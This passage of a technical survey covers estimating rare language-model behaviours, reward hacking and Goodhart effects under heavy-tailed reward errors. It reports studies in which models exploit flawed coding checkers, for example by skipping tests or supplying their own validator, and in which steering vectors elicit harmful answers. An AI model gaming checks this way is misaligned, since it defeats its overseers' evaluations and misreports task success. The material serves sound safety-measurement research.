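The full method still worked well. With a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model, the gold reward model preferred the policy's summary to the reference 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO, 71.4% after two rounds of the new method and 73.6% after three. The method also changes the KL penalty, measuring it from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate test with one random seed, PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only that change reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. The KL change therefore accounts for most of the gain at two rounds, and the remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between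 seeds. The toy problem, where Ackermann and colleagues left the weights as they were, gives clearer evidence for the correction itself. Three rounds led to a nearly optimal policy, while ordinary training stagnated.

The correction needs the current policy's probabilities, so a developer can apply it only once that policy exists.

### Proteins chosen by the model that scores them

Protein designers face a similar problem. They measure the fitness of some proteins (their brightness, for instance), train a model to predict fitness, and make new proteins that the model rates highly. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift, meaning that the training data determine which inputs the model is used on next, while the relation between input and label stays the same. In their main experiments, they draw designs with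 probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted fitness). This is the tilt formula with λ in place of 1/β and a uniform starting distribution.

They do not estimate an average. For each design, they give a set of plausible fitness values, built in four steps:

1. Pick a candidate value for the design's fitness and add the design to the data with that value.
2. For every data point, measure how badly a model trained on all the others predicts it.
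3. Weight each of these errors by the point's probability under the design distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. The design distribution in this ratio is the one that would have resulted from training without that point.
4. Keep the candidate value if the design's own error is no larger than the weighted 90th percentile.

The resulting set contains the true fitness at least 90% of the time, for any prediction model and any amount of training data. That rate is an average over training sets and designs, so it can be lower for a particular kind of design. The guarantee holds only if fitness depends on the protein in the same way for the training data and the designs, the training distribution could have produced every design, and the designer can calculate the weights.

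On a complete dataset of 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, the prediction sets contained the true value 90% to 92.4% of the time. At λ = 6, with 96 or 192 training examples, many of the sets covered the entire range of fitness, so they were valid but useless. In a second experiment, on virus shell proteins, the share of sets with infinite size was near zero up to λ = 4 and above 17% at λ = 7. At λ = 7, only a handful of the 990,000 labelled sequences could represent designed ones, compared with several thousand at λ = 1.

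An infinite set is a visible warning, unlike a perfect effective sample size. The method can give this warning because it assigns a weight to the design itself. Suppose we applied a simpler version, with a fixed model, to the rare flaw and 1,000 ordinary samples. When the output being tested is the flawed one, it has 96% of the total weight, so the method can't exclude any value. But getting this warning requires first drawing an output from the optimised distribution. That is easy when a formula defines the distribution over a few thousand proteins, but for a language model it usually means training the policy.

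The sets can also show when to stop optimising. When the goal was red fluorescence, the average predicted fitness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2 the sets lay entirely above the fitness of a natural protein less often. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using curves of these two quantities to choose λ before paying for laboratory work.

### Collapsing weights as an alarm

If the weights collapse whenever a policy has moved far away, the collapse might be a sign of reward hacking. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an exploratory study from 2026, tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model that plays a word-guessing game. There are only 156 possible guesses, so the weights are exact. The study used games logged from a policy trained to solve the puzzle to evaluate other policies.

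The effective sample size, as a share of the logged data, was 0.00 for every confirmed hacking policy in the evaluation. For a policy that had only drifted, the reweighted score was 0.397, within the range of 0.385 to 0.401 seen in actual play. But a policy can also move far from its starting point by getting better, and even the best of the honestly improved policies had an effective sample size of 0.03, below the author's reliability threshold. None of six diagnostics passed a test for being specific to hacking.

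A simpler measure separated the groups more clearly. It is the share of a policy's guesses that the logging policy would have made only at its minimum exploration rate. This share was at most 5% for benign policies, 12% for a bad one and 15–16% for the hackers. All these results come from a single random seed. The hackers were also trained to imitate a scripted cheat, because seven attempts to produce a hacker through reinforcement learning failed. The weights may look different for a hack learned through reinforcement learning.

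### When to trust a reweighted estimate

Reweighting is suited to cases where training changes the policy only slightly, by altering how often it does things it already does. A developer can sample and score outputs once, then forecast the results for several values of β. They can use most of their gold labels on the outputs with the largest weights. The forecast is somewhat reliable if exp(KL) is far below the sample size and the behaviour being forecast appears in the sample dozens of times. Even then, it describes the ideal tilt, which a real run may not reach. None of these studies used reweighted samples to predict a failure before a language model's training run.

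A clean estimate does not account for outputs that never appeared in the sample. With ten thousand samples, there is a 37% chance of missing a flaw that occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs, and a one-in-a-billion flaw would almost certainly go unseen even in a million samples. An evaluator who suspects a particular rare behaviour has to sample from a distribution built to produce it more often.

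## How can the probability of a behaviour too rare to sample be measured?

Rare-event estimation starts from a suspected behaviour. The evaluator builds a second distribution, called the proposal, that produces the behaviour often. They then sample from the proposal and correct the estimate for the behaviour's increased frequency.

### Making the behaviour common, then correcting for it

Let p be the policy under test and q the proposal. Let f(y) be 1 if output y shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. With N samples from the proposal,

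estimate = (1/N) · Σ f(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

The ratio p/q is an importance weight, but the target is now a policy that already exists, so the evaluator can run both models on each output and calculate that output's weight exactly.

If a behaviour occurs once in 10 million outputs, and a proposal distribution makes every such output 5 million times more likely, half of the proposal's outputs will show the behaviour. Each of these counts as one five-millionth of an occurrence. A thousand samples from the proposal then give the behaviour's original probability to within about 3%, whereas plain sampling would need 10 billion samples for the same precision.

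The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the proposal gives some probability to every output that shows the behaviour and that the policy can produce. Language models meet this condition, but it says nothing about how far a single estimate may be from the average. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

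variance = (μ²/N) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

Here μ is the true probability and r is the share of the proposal's outputs that show the behaviour. The chi-squared divergence χ² compares the policy with the proposal on those outputs alone. It is zero only if the proposal preserves the policy's relative frequencies of the different ways the behaviour can happen. A perfect proposal would be the policy restricted to outputs that show the behaviour. A single sample from it would give μ exactly, but building it requires knowing μ.

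### A precise estimate that is 10,000 times too low

Suppose a coding model cheats in two ways: it takes a careless shortcut once in 10,000 outputs and carries out a deliberate plan once in 100 million. The evaluator considers only the plan, and builds a proposal distribution that produces the plan half the time and the shortcut once in a million outputs.

A sample of 1,000 from this proposal contains no shortcut 99.9% of the time. In those cases it contains about 500 plans, all with the same weight, so the effective sample size of the cheating outputs is as high as possible. The estimate is 1 in 100 million with an apparent error of 3%, but the true figure is 10,000 times higher. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, a shortcut appears with a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to about 10%, a thousand times too high. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, although almost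 everyone who uses it gets a number that is far too low. Plain sampling would have done better here, since 30,000 ordinary outputs would probably include the shortcut.

Importance weights are never negative, so the probability that an unbiased estimate is k or more times the true value is at most 1/k. No such limit applies to underestimates. A high estimate is therefore fairly strong evidence that a behaviour is at least roughly that common, but a low estimate may only mean that the proposal distribution missed the most likely route to the behaviour.

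### Searching for prompts that trigger a token

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of the problem, estimating how often a random prompt makes a model output a given token. The model always output its most probable next token, so only the prompt was random, and they drew its tokens independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran transformers with one, two and four layers on 4.3 billion prompts from each of eight distributions. They then tested each estimation method on 256 tokens per distribution, with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and allowed it only 65,536 runs of the model.

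One of their proposals is an exponential tilt:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( M(x)/T )

M(x) is the logit that the model gives the target token after prompt x, and T plays the same role as β in training. Wu and Hilton sampled from this distribution with a random walk that changes one token of the prompt at a time. A simpler method tilts the distribution of tokens at each position separately, using gradients to estimate how much each token would raise the target's logit. The simpler method did better on the smaller models, but the random walk did better on the larger ones, where they think combinations of tokens matter more.

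Another method, activation extrapolation, uses ordinary prompts instead of searching for one that triggers the behaviour. The evaluator runs these prompts and records the model's activations (its internal numbers) just before the output. The main version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This makes n² artificial activations from n runs, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. Treating the two parts as independent is an approximation, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

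Wu and Hilton pursue this approach because finding an input that triggers a behaviour can be infeasible even when the behaviour's probability is easy to estimate. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the function as random gives that hash a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. In their experiments, though, the search-based proposals were more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling.

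That ranking depended on how they scored the estimates. Many estimates were exactly zero, which made their loss function undefined. They therefore first fitted a correction to each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. Their loss also penalises a tenfold underestimate nearly five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. The search-based estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation overestimated the probabilities, especially for those tokens. The paper also introduced a method that reaches the event in stages. Each stage keeps the activations closest to producing the target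 token, makes varied copies of them and raises the threshold for the next stage. If nine stages each keep one activation in ten, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹.

When over- and underestimates were penalised about equally, the staged method was the most accurate for the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better than the staged method because its errors were mostly overestimates. The reference values are rough at a probability of 10⁻⁹, because the behaviour occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a standard error of 48%. Nobody has tested the staged method on models of modern size, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any real text.

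### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Reward hacks usually involve whole responses, and the same prompt can lead to a good response or a bad one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds the prompt fixed and estimates how often a model's response would be harmful. Given 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

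Angell and colleagues sample from the same model with a steering vector added to its activations. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on unsafe and on safe examples. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but also answers that the original model would hardly ever write. To limit this mismatch, they mix the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original's, and they can also let the original model take over after the first few tokens. After the handover, tokens are sampled with their original probabilities, so only the opening tokens affect the importance weight. They choose the steering strength, the mixture and the point of handover using a trial run on 10% of the requests.

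The estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴. The comparison cannot confirm estimates much below that level, because at 10⁻⁴, 10,000 plain samples contain only one harmful answer on average, and Angell and colleagues left out the requests for which plain sampling found none.

They also had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 in the rewording with the highest estimate. Plain sampling supported the high estimates, but the very low ones have no such check and could also result from a proposal that missed the most likely harmful answer. Still, an evaluator who wants to know what training might reinforce should measure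 the behaviour on the actual training prompts, not on similar ones.

### Reaching one in a billion by changing the weights

A steering vector is a blunt tool, and Angell and colleagues need examples of the harmful behaviour to build it. Yang and colleagues instead fine-tune a copy of the model to serve as the proposal, a method they call Iterative Unalignment. At each of 300 steps they draw 128 outputs from the current copy and change its weights to increase

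search signal − λ · (KL divergence of the copy from the original)

This has the same form as training with a KL penalty, with the search signal in place of the reward. The signal has to be informative before the behaviour has ever occurred. If the behaviour is producing a certain token anywhere in the output, the signal is the average log-probability of that token over all positions. The method automatically raises λ when the effective sample size is too low and lowers λ when that size is high enough.

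The chi-squared divergence in the variance formula is hard to penalise directly, because its largest contributions come from outputs that the copy has almost stopped producing, and a batch of samples usually misses them. The KL divergence of the copy from the original can be measured from samples, because it depends mainly on outputs that the copy does produce.

Yang and colleagues chose token events because they could find the true probabilities another way. For each ordinary output, they added up the probabilities that the model assigned to the target token at every position up to its first appearance. On average, this sum equals the probability that the token appears, and every output contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears in it. For the rarest events, the estimates had a standard error of about 1%.

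The table shows how many samples it took on GPT-2 Small for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The last column includes the compute used to train the proposal, and a value below 1 means plain sampling took less compute.

| Event | True probability | Plain samples | Samples from the proposal | Saving in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
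| One token, within 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| Three tokens in order, within 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in order, within 10 | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times |

For events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, 128 samples after training were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 on average. The largest model tested, Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters, needed 1,445 samples for one-token events, while GPT-2 needed 349.

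These events suit the method unusually well, because the log-probability of a token is an almost ideal guide to whether it will appear. If the event is instead that an agent deletes important data, the evaluator has to invent a signal, such as the probability of a delete command. A signal that is too broad mostly wastes samples. A signal that overlooks a route to the event can make that route rarer in the proposal, and the penalty will not restore its probability. Yang and colleagues warn that one cannot be sure from the observed weights that the proposal covers unseen routes. The outputs in their experiments were at most 50 tokens long, far shorter than a current model's reasoning.

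Some methods need no trained proposal. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) cuts a finished response at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to a score. When Yang and colleagues tried this on their own events, it found no examples of those with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) also samples from the original model, but during generation it shifts effort towards partial responses that look more likely to lead to the event, judging by the model's internal representations.

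Other researchers return to random prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which inputs a model tends to fail on and estimates error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only a model's responses, so the researchers could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessively long output. They generate artificial prompts from another model's token embeddings, so their probabilities are useful for comparing models but are not the rates users would see.

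### Borrowed reasoning as a warning of reward hacking

Each of these methods measures one fixed model. In 2026 the non-profit research group EleutherAI tested whether such estimates could also give early warning of reward hacking during training. It used coding problems that each had a secure checker and a deliberately flawed one. One flawed checker skipped its tests if the code contained a certain string, and another let the submission supply its own validator. A program counted as a hack if it passed the flawed checker but failed the secure one. Every prompt included a hint with enough information to cheat.

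EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on 14 types of exploit and tracked its behaviour on ten others. The group used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, instead of reinforcement learning because supervised runs were cheaper and more predictable. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also describes the group's earlier finding that reinforcement learning produced hacks less readily than expected.

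The proposal comes from a technique called reasoning interpolation:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, the donor, on test problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between.
2. Let the donor reason before it answers. It still produced an exploit about 34% of the time, and its reasoning usually set out the plan to do so.
3. Put the opening words of that reasoning at the start of the subject model's own reasoning, and let the subject continue.
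4. Weight each resulting exploit by the opening's probability under the subject divided by its probability under the donor.

The fine-tuning does not directly train the donor's reasoning, so the wording of that reasoning should stay close to what the subject would write. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the subject, compared with −28.8 for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −44.5 for those from a Qwen donor. The donor's openings led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Sonnet's and 3.8% for the Qwen donor's.

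EleutherAI compared the estimates with rates measured by plain sampling, using up to 64 attempts per problem.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate at that checkpoint rests on only two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty is far smaller than the error. An error this large could wrongly suggest that a run is too short to discover a hack. In a run with 76,800 samples, like the one by Lyu and colleagues, the measured rate implies about 22 exploits before any reinforcement, while the estimate implies 0.0002. The later estimates are closer, although some are above 1,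 which is impossible for a probability, and by those checkpoints exploits are common enough to find easily by plain sampling.

### Does the trend predict which exploits will emerge?

EleutherAI then used the direction of the estimates, ignoring their size, to predict whether the rate for a given type of exploit would pass 10% at any point in training. The forecast score was the slope of the estimate against the logarithm of the checkpoint number. There were 16 cases, each a type of exploit paired with a model, and the rate passed 10% in six of them.

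The measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Source of the estimate | AUC, first two checkpoints | AUC, first three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Donor from a different model | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
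| Log-probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

EleutherAI considers this task too easy. All six positive cases and two of the ten negative cases came from the model trained on exploits. The other eight negative cases came from models trained on unrelated material. A forecaster who knew only which model had trained on exploits would reach an AUC of 0.90. The improvement to 1.00 depends on ranking the two exploit types that did not emerge below the six that did, which would happen by chance one time in 28.

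In a real reinforcement-learning run, the hacks that emerge and those that fail to emerge both come from the same training data. Training may also produce an exploit that nobody has thought to monitor, whereas the donor needs examples of each exploit in advance.

The trend is also noisy. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the overall estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. The published comparison also omits an obvious alternative, the slope of the rate measured by plain sampling, which rose about fifteenfold over the first three checkpoints in the table. The borrowed reasoning could still have an advantage for four of the exploit types, because plain sampling found no examples of them before checkpoint 25.

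### Exploits without a plan to exploit

To find out why the early estimates were so low, EleutherAI searched the subject's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass" in cases where it had hacked without a borrowed opening.

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
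| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

Most early exploits looked accidental. The model reasoned about the problem in an ordinary way and then wrote code that happened to pass the flawed checker. Later, it usually discussed the exploit before writing the code, but this discussion tended to start well into the reasoning. The borrowed openings start with such discussion, so they cover deliberate exploits and largely miss accidental ones, as in the example with the shortcut and the plan.

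A word search is a crude test because a model can plan a hack without using any of the listed words. There were also only four exploits at checkpoint 6. But the result suggests why the trend in the estimates might be informative when their level is not. The estimates follow the growth of deliberate hacking, which accounted for few of the early exploits and most of the later ones.

### A measurement of the present policy

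A rough estimate of a rare behaviour's probability would be good enough to predict what optimisation will do. Under the exponential tilt, a tenfold error in the estimate changes the over-score at which a flaw takes up half of all outputs by only 2.3β. But the missed route in EleutherAI's study caused a much larger error. At the first checkpoint, that over-score is 8.1β using the measured rate and 19.6β using the estimated rate, so a developer relying on the estimate would think the reward far safer than it was.

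Even an exact probability describes only the current policy, which further training may change. Only the trend across checkpoints has been tested as a forecast, and that test was in supervised fine-tuning, on a task that the training data nearly revealed.

For now, a high estimate is a good reason to examine the reward before training. Plain sampling is still worth doing when the estimate is low, because the estimate may have missed a route to the behaviour. An evaluator can reduce this risk by building several proposals around different ways of failing and taking the highest estimate. A proper test of the trend would follow reinforcement-learning runs in which only some exploits spread, and compare the trend with a simple count of exploits at each checkpoint.

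## What do the largest errors of a reward imply for strong optimisation?

An evaluator has to name a rare behaviour in advance to estimate its probability. A more general approach is to ask how large a reward's errors can get, and how quickly they become rarer as they grow. Under some assumptions, the extreme end of the error distribution, called its tail, determines whether strong optimisation raises the true value of the outputs or only the error.

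### Light tails, heavy tails and the tail index

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal distribution has a light tail. Financial returns have a heavy tail, and a single day's return can outweigh those of a year of ordinary days.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, has a standard way to describe tails. Choose a high threshold and keep only the values above it, called exceedances. For most common distributions, the amount y by which these values exceed the threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

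P(excess > y) = (1 + ξ·y/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ).

| Tail index | Shape of the tail | Share of exceedances more than 10σ above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (here 0.5) | Falls like a power of y | 2.8% |
| Zero | Falls exponentially | 0.005% |
| Negative (here −0.2) | Stops at a maximum, 5σ above the threshold | None |

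A positive index always means a heavy tail, but an index of zero doesn't show whether the tail is heavy. The normal and exponential distributions have an index of zero, and so does the lognormal, which is heavy-tailed.

### Two kinds of error, two outcomes

Let the proxy reward be U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the reward's error. Suppose V and X are independent standard normal variables. Among outputs with proxy score u, V and X add up to u, so by symmetry each averages u/2. Selecting higher scores therefore always raises the expected true value.

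For other errors, let p be the density of V and h the density of X. Then

E[V | U = u] = ∫ v·p(v)·h(u − v) dv / ∫ p(v)·h(u − v) dv

This is an average of v under its ordinary distribution, weighted by how likely the error is to equal u − v. With a normal error, an output of true value 1 gets exp(u − ½) times the weight of an output of true value 0, so a high score strongly favours good outputs. Suppose instead that the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed with index 1/3 and has a density that falls roughly as 1/x⁴. At u = 100, the ratio of the two weights is then only about (100/99)⁴, or 1.04. As u grows, the weights approach equality and the expected true value approaches its ordinary mean of 0.

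| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

The heavy-tailed error also has a larger variance (3 instead of 1), but this doesn't explain the decline, because a normal error with variance 3 would give u/4, which still rises without limit. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore one possible cause of the rise and fall of gold reward under best-of-n sampling.

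An error with an exponential tail gives an intermediate result. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the limits for a true value that has a maximum. Suppose half of all answers are correct, with a true value of 1, and the rest have a true value of 0. With a standard normal error, an answer with a high enough score is almost certainly correct. With a Laplace error, which has exponential tails, the chance that an answer is correct levels off at 73% as its score rises, if the error's scale is 1. With a t-distributed error, that chance goes back to 50%.

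The decline may come too late to observe. Gui and colleagues simulated selection from up to 512 candidates and found a clear downturn for t distributions with six or fewer degrees of freedom, but not for one with 30. With ν degrees of freedom, the benefit of selection eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), where N is the number of candidates. Halving the benefit then takes 8 times as many candidates when ν is 3 and about a billion times as many when ν is 30.

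### What a KL penalty does to a heavy tail

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether the usual KL divergence penalty protects training against such errors. They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

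The proof takes outputs with rewards above a high threshold and slightly raises their share. Suppose the probability that a reward exceeds x is 1/x³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. Raising their share to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the share of rewards above a million to 0.001% also adds about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If rewards were standard normal, adding 15 to the average would require a divergence of at least 112 nats. With the threshold at a million, 99.999% of outputs still come from the original distribution, so the average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law.

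For a heavy-tailed reward, the constant Z in the tilt formula is infinite at every value of β, so the formula gives no optimal policy. Real models have a maximum output length and can produce only finitely many texts, so the reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well.

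This result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. The favourable result does. When the two are independent and light-tailed, the tilt factor splits in two:

exp( (v + x)/β ) = exp( v/β ) · exp( x/β )

Training then changes the distribution of true values exactly as it would if the reward had no error, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. As β shrinks, the expected true value grows without limit, unless the true value itself has a maximum. (If the error has an exponential tail, the optimum exists only while β is larger than the tail's scale.)

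Kwa and colleagues also proved two theorems about optimisation that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value of the remaining outputs approaches the mean over all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no maximum, the expected true value of the remaining outputs grows without limit.

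In their best-of-n simulations, the true value had a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between proxy and true value was about 0.89. With normal errors, the true value of the selected sample rose steadily up to n = 65,536. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, it usually peaked at an n between about 100 and 1,000 and then declined. So even a proxy that correlates highly with true value can fail under moderate selection.

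They then built a heavy-tailed reward for a model with a billion parameters by adding an error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training algorithm adjusted its KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it produced "the" in very large numbers, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

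In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a reward heavy-tailed without changing its ranking of outputs, by raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. The altered reward has the same ranking accuracy as the original, and best-of-n picks the same responses with either. But when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the altered scores with a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed.

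Replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily, made the gold reward level off instead. The example with rewards above 1,000 shows why. The change that had a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a Rényi divergence of order 2 of 11.5 nats, and the change involving rewards above a million has one of 18.4 nats. A Rényi penalty protects against extreme scores, but it also heavily penalises learning a good behaviour that the starting policy rarely shows.

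### Light-tailed errors that depend on quality

Independence is a strong assumption, since a reward model may make larger mistakes on bad answers than on good ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped it for normal distributions. If the true value has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected true value at high proxy scores is about

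u · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is u/2 again. They assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the slope positive. If the error varies more than the true value, the slope can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra point of proxy reward lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point, even though neither the true value nor the error is heavy-tailed.

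An error can also do damage while averaging zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true value is standard normal, and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A proxy score above 6 is then about a million times more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error than from an output that is truly that good. The expected true value levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre outputs a high score still favours those with true values near 1.)

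Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe a similar effect for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Best-of-n first improves accuracy, because the averages matter most among a few candidates. With enough candidates the highest score usually belongs to a wrong answer. For normal scores with means μ and standard deviations σ, they put the crossover at roughly

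n = exp( (μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / ( 2·(σ_wrong − σ_correct)² ) )

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, the formula puts the crossover at n of about 3,000. It is only a leading-order approximation, and if half of the answers are correct, the exact normal tails put the crossover at about 44,000. An evaluator who used the formula to choose a safe n would be too cautious here. Small errors in the estimated standard deviations would also change the result greatly.

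Dependence between the error and the true value can make heavy-tailed errors worse too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form, in which outputs with low true value tend to have the largest errors. The true value has a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, but if the error's tail falls as 1/x², the average true value among outputs scoring above 100 is only about 0.0001. In this family of examples, a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster, so the tail index alone doesn't determine how much harm optimisation does.

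### What tails do real reward models have?

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. The first, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and its rewards looked approximately normally distributed. The second, Starling 7B, gave an ambiguous result on random tokens, but its rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model again looked approximately normal.

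Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with high Starling rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. The chat model was so unlikely to write this sequence that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, in which a small divergence brings a huge reward. A stronger search might have found higher rewards.

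These measurements are of the reward, not its error. Kwa and colleagues think a light-tailed reward is unlikely to have a heavy-tailed error, because the error and the true value would have to cancel at the extremes. But if the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why the gold reward fell in the 2022 overoptimisation experiments. The researchers suggest that the errors depended on the true value.

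Measuring that dependence requires gold labels. Gui and colleagues used answers whose correctness a program can check, and compared the share of correct answers among the highest-ranked candidates with the share among all candidates. Across five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt, selection rarely lowered accuracy, and did so only in code generation. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, they gave one reward model only the answers. Accuracy then peaked at 4 candidates instead of 64, and at 256 candidates it was 6 percentage points below that peak. But when they kept the usual question-and-answer format and masked the question, accuracy peaked at 96 candidates and showed no significant decline afterwards, so the missing question alone does not explain the earlier decline.

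### How many scores does a tail estimate need?

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tests how far to trust a tail index computed from language-model outputs. The study measured toxicity scores, not reward errors, but the statistical problems are the same. Four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each continued up to 30,000 prompts, and the Detoxify classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic.

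A pilot with 2,000 prompts compared a Qwen model with a copy that had noise added to its inputs. The tail indices were 0.69 and 0.97, an apparent difference of 0.28, and the generalised Pareto distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for both. With 30,000 prompts, the indices were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

The standard error of an estimated index is about (1 + ξ)/√m, where m is the number of exceedances. The pilot used the top 5% of scores, so m was only 100, and the difference of 0.28 was about one standard error. To detect a true difference of 0.10 four times in five, each group needs about

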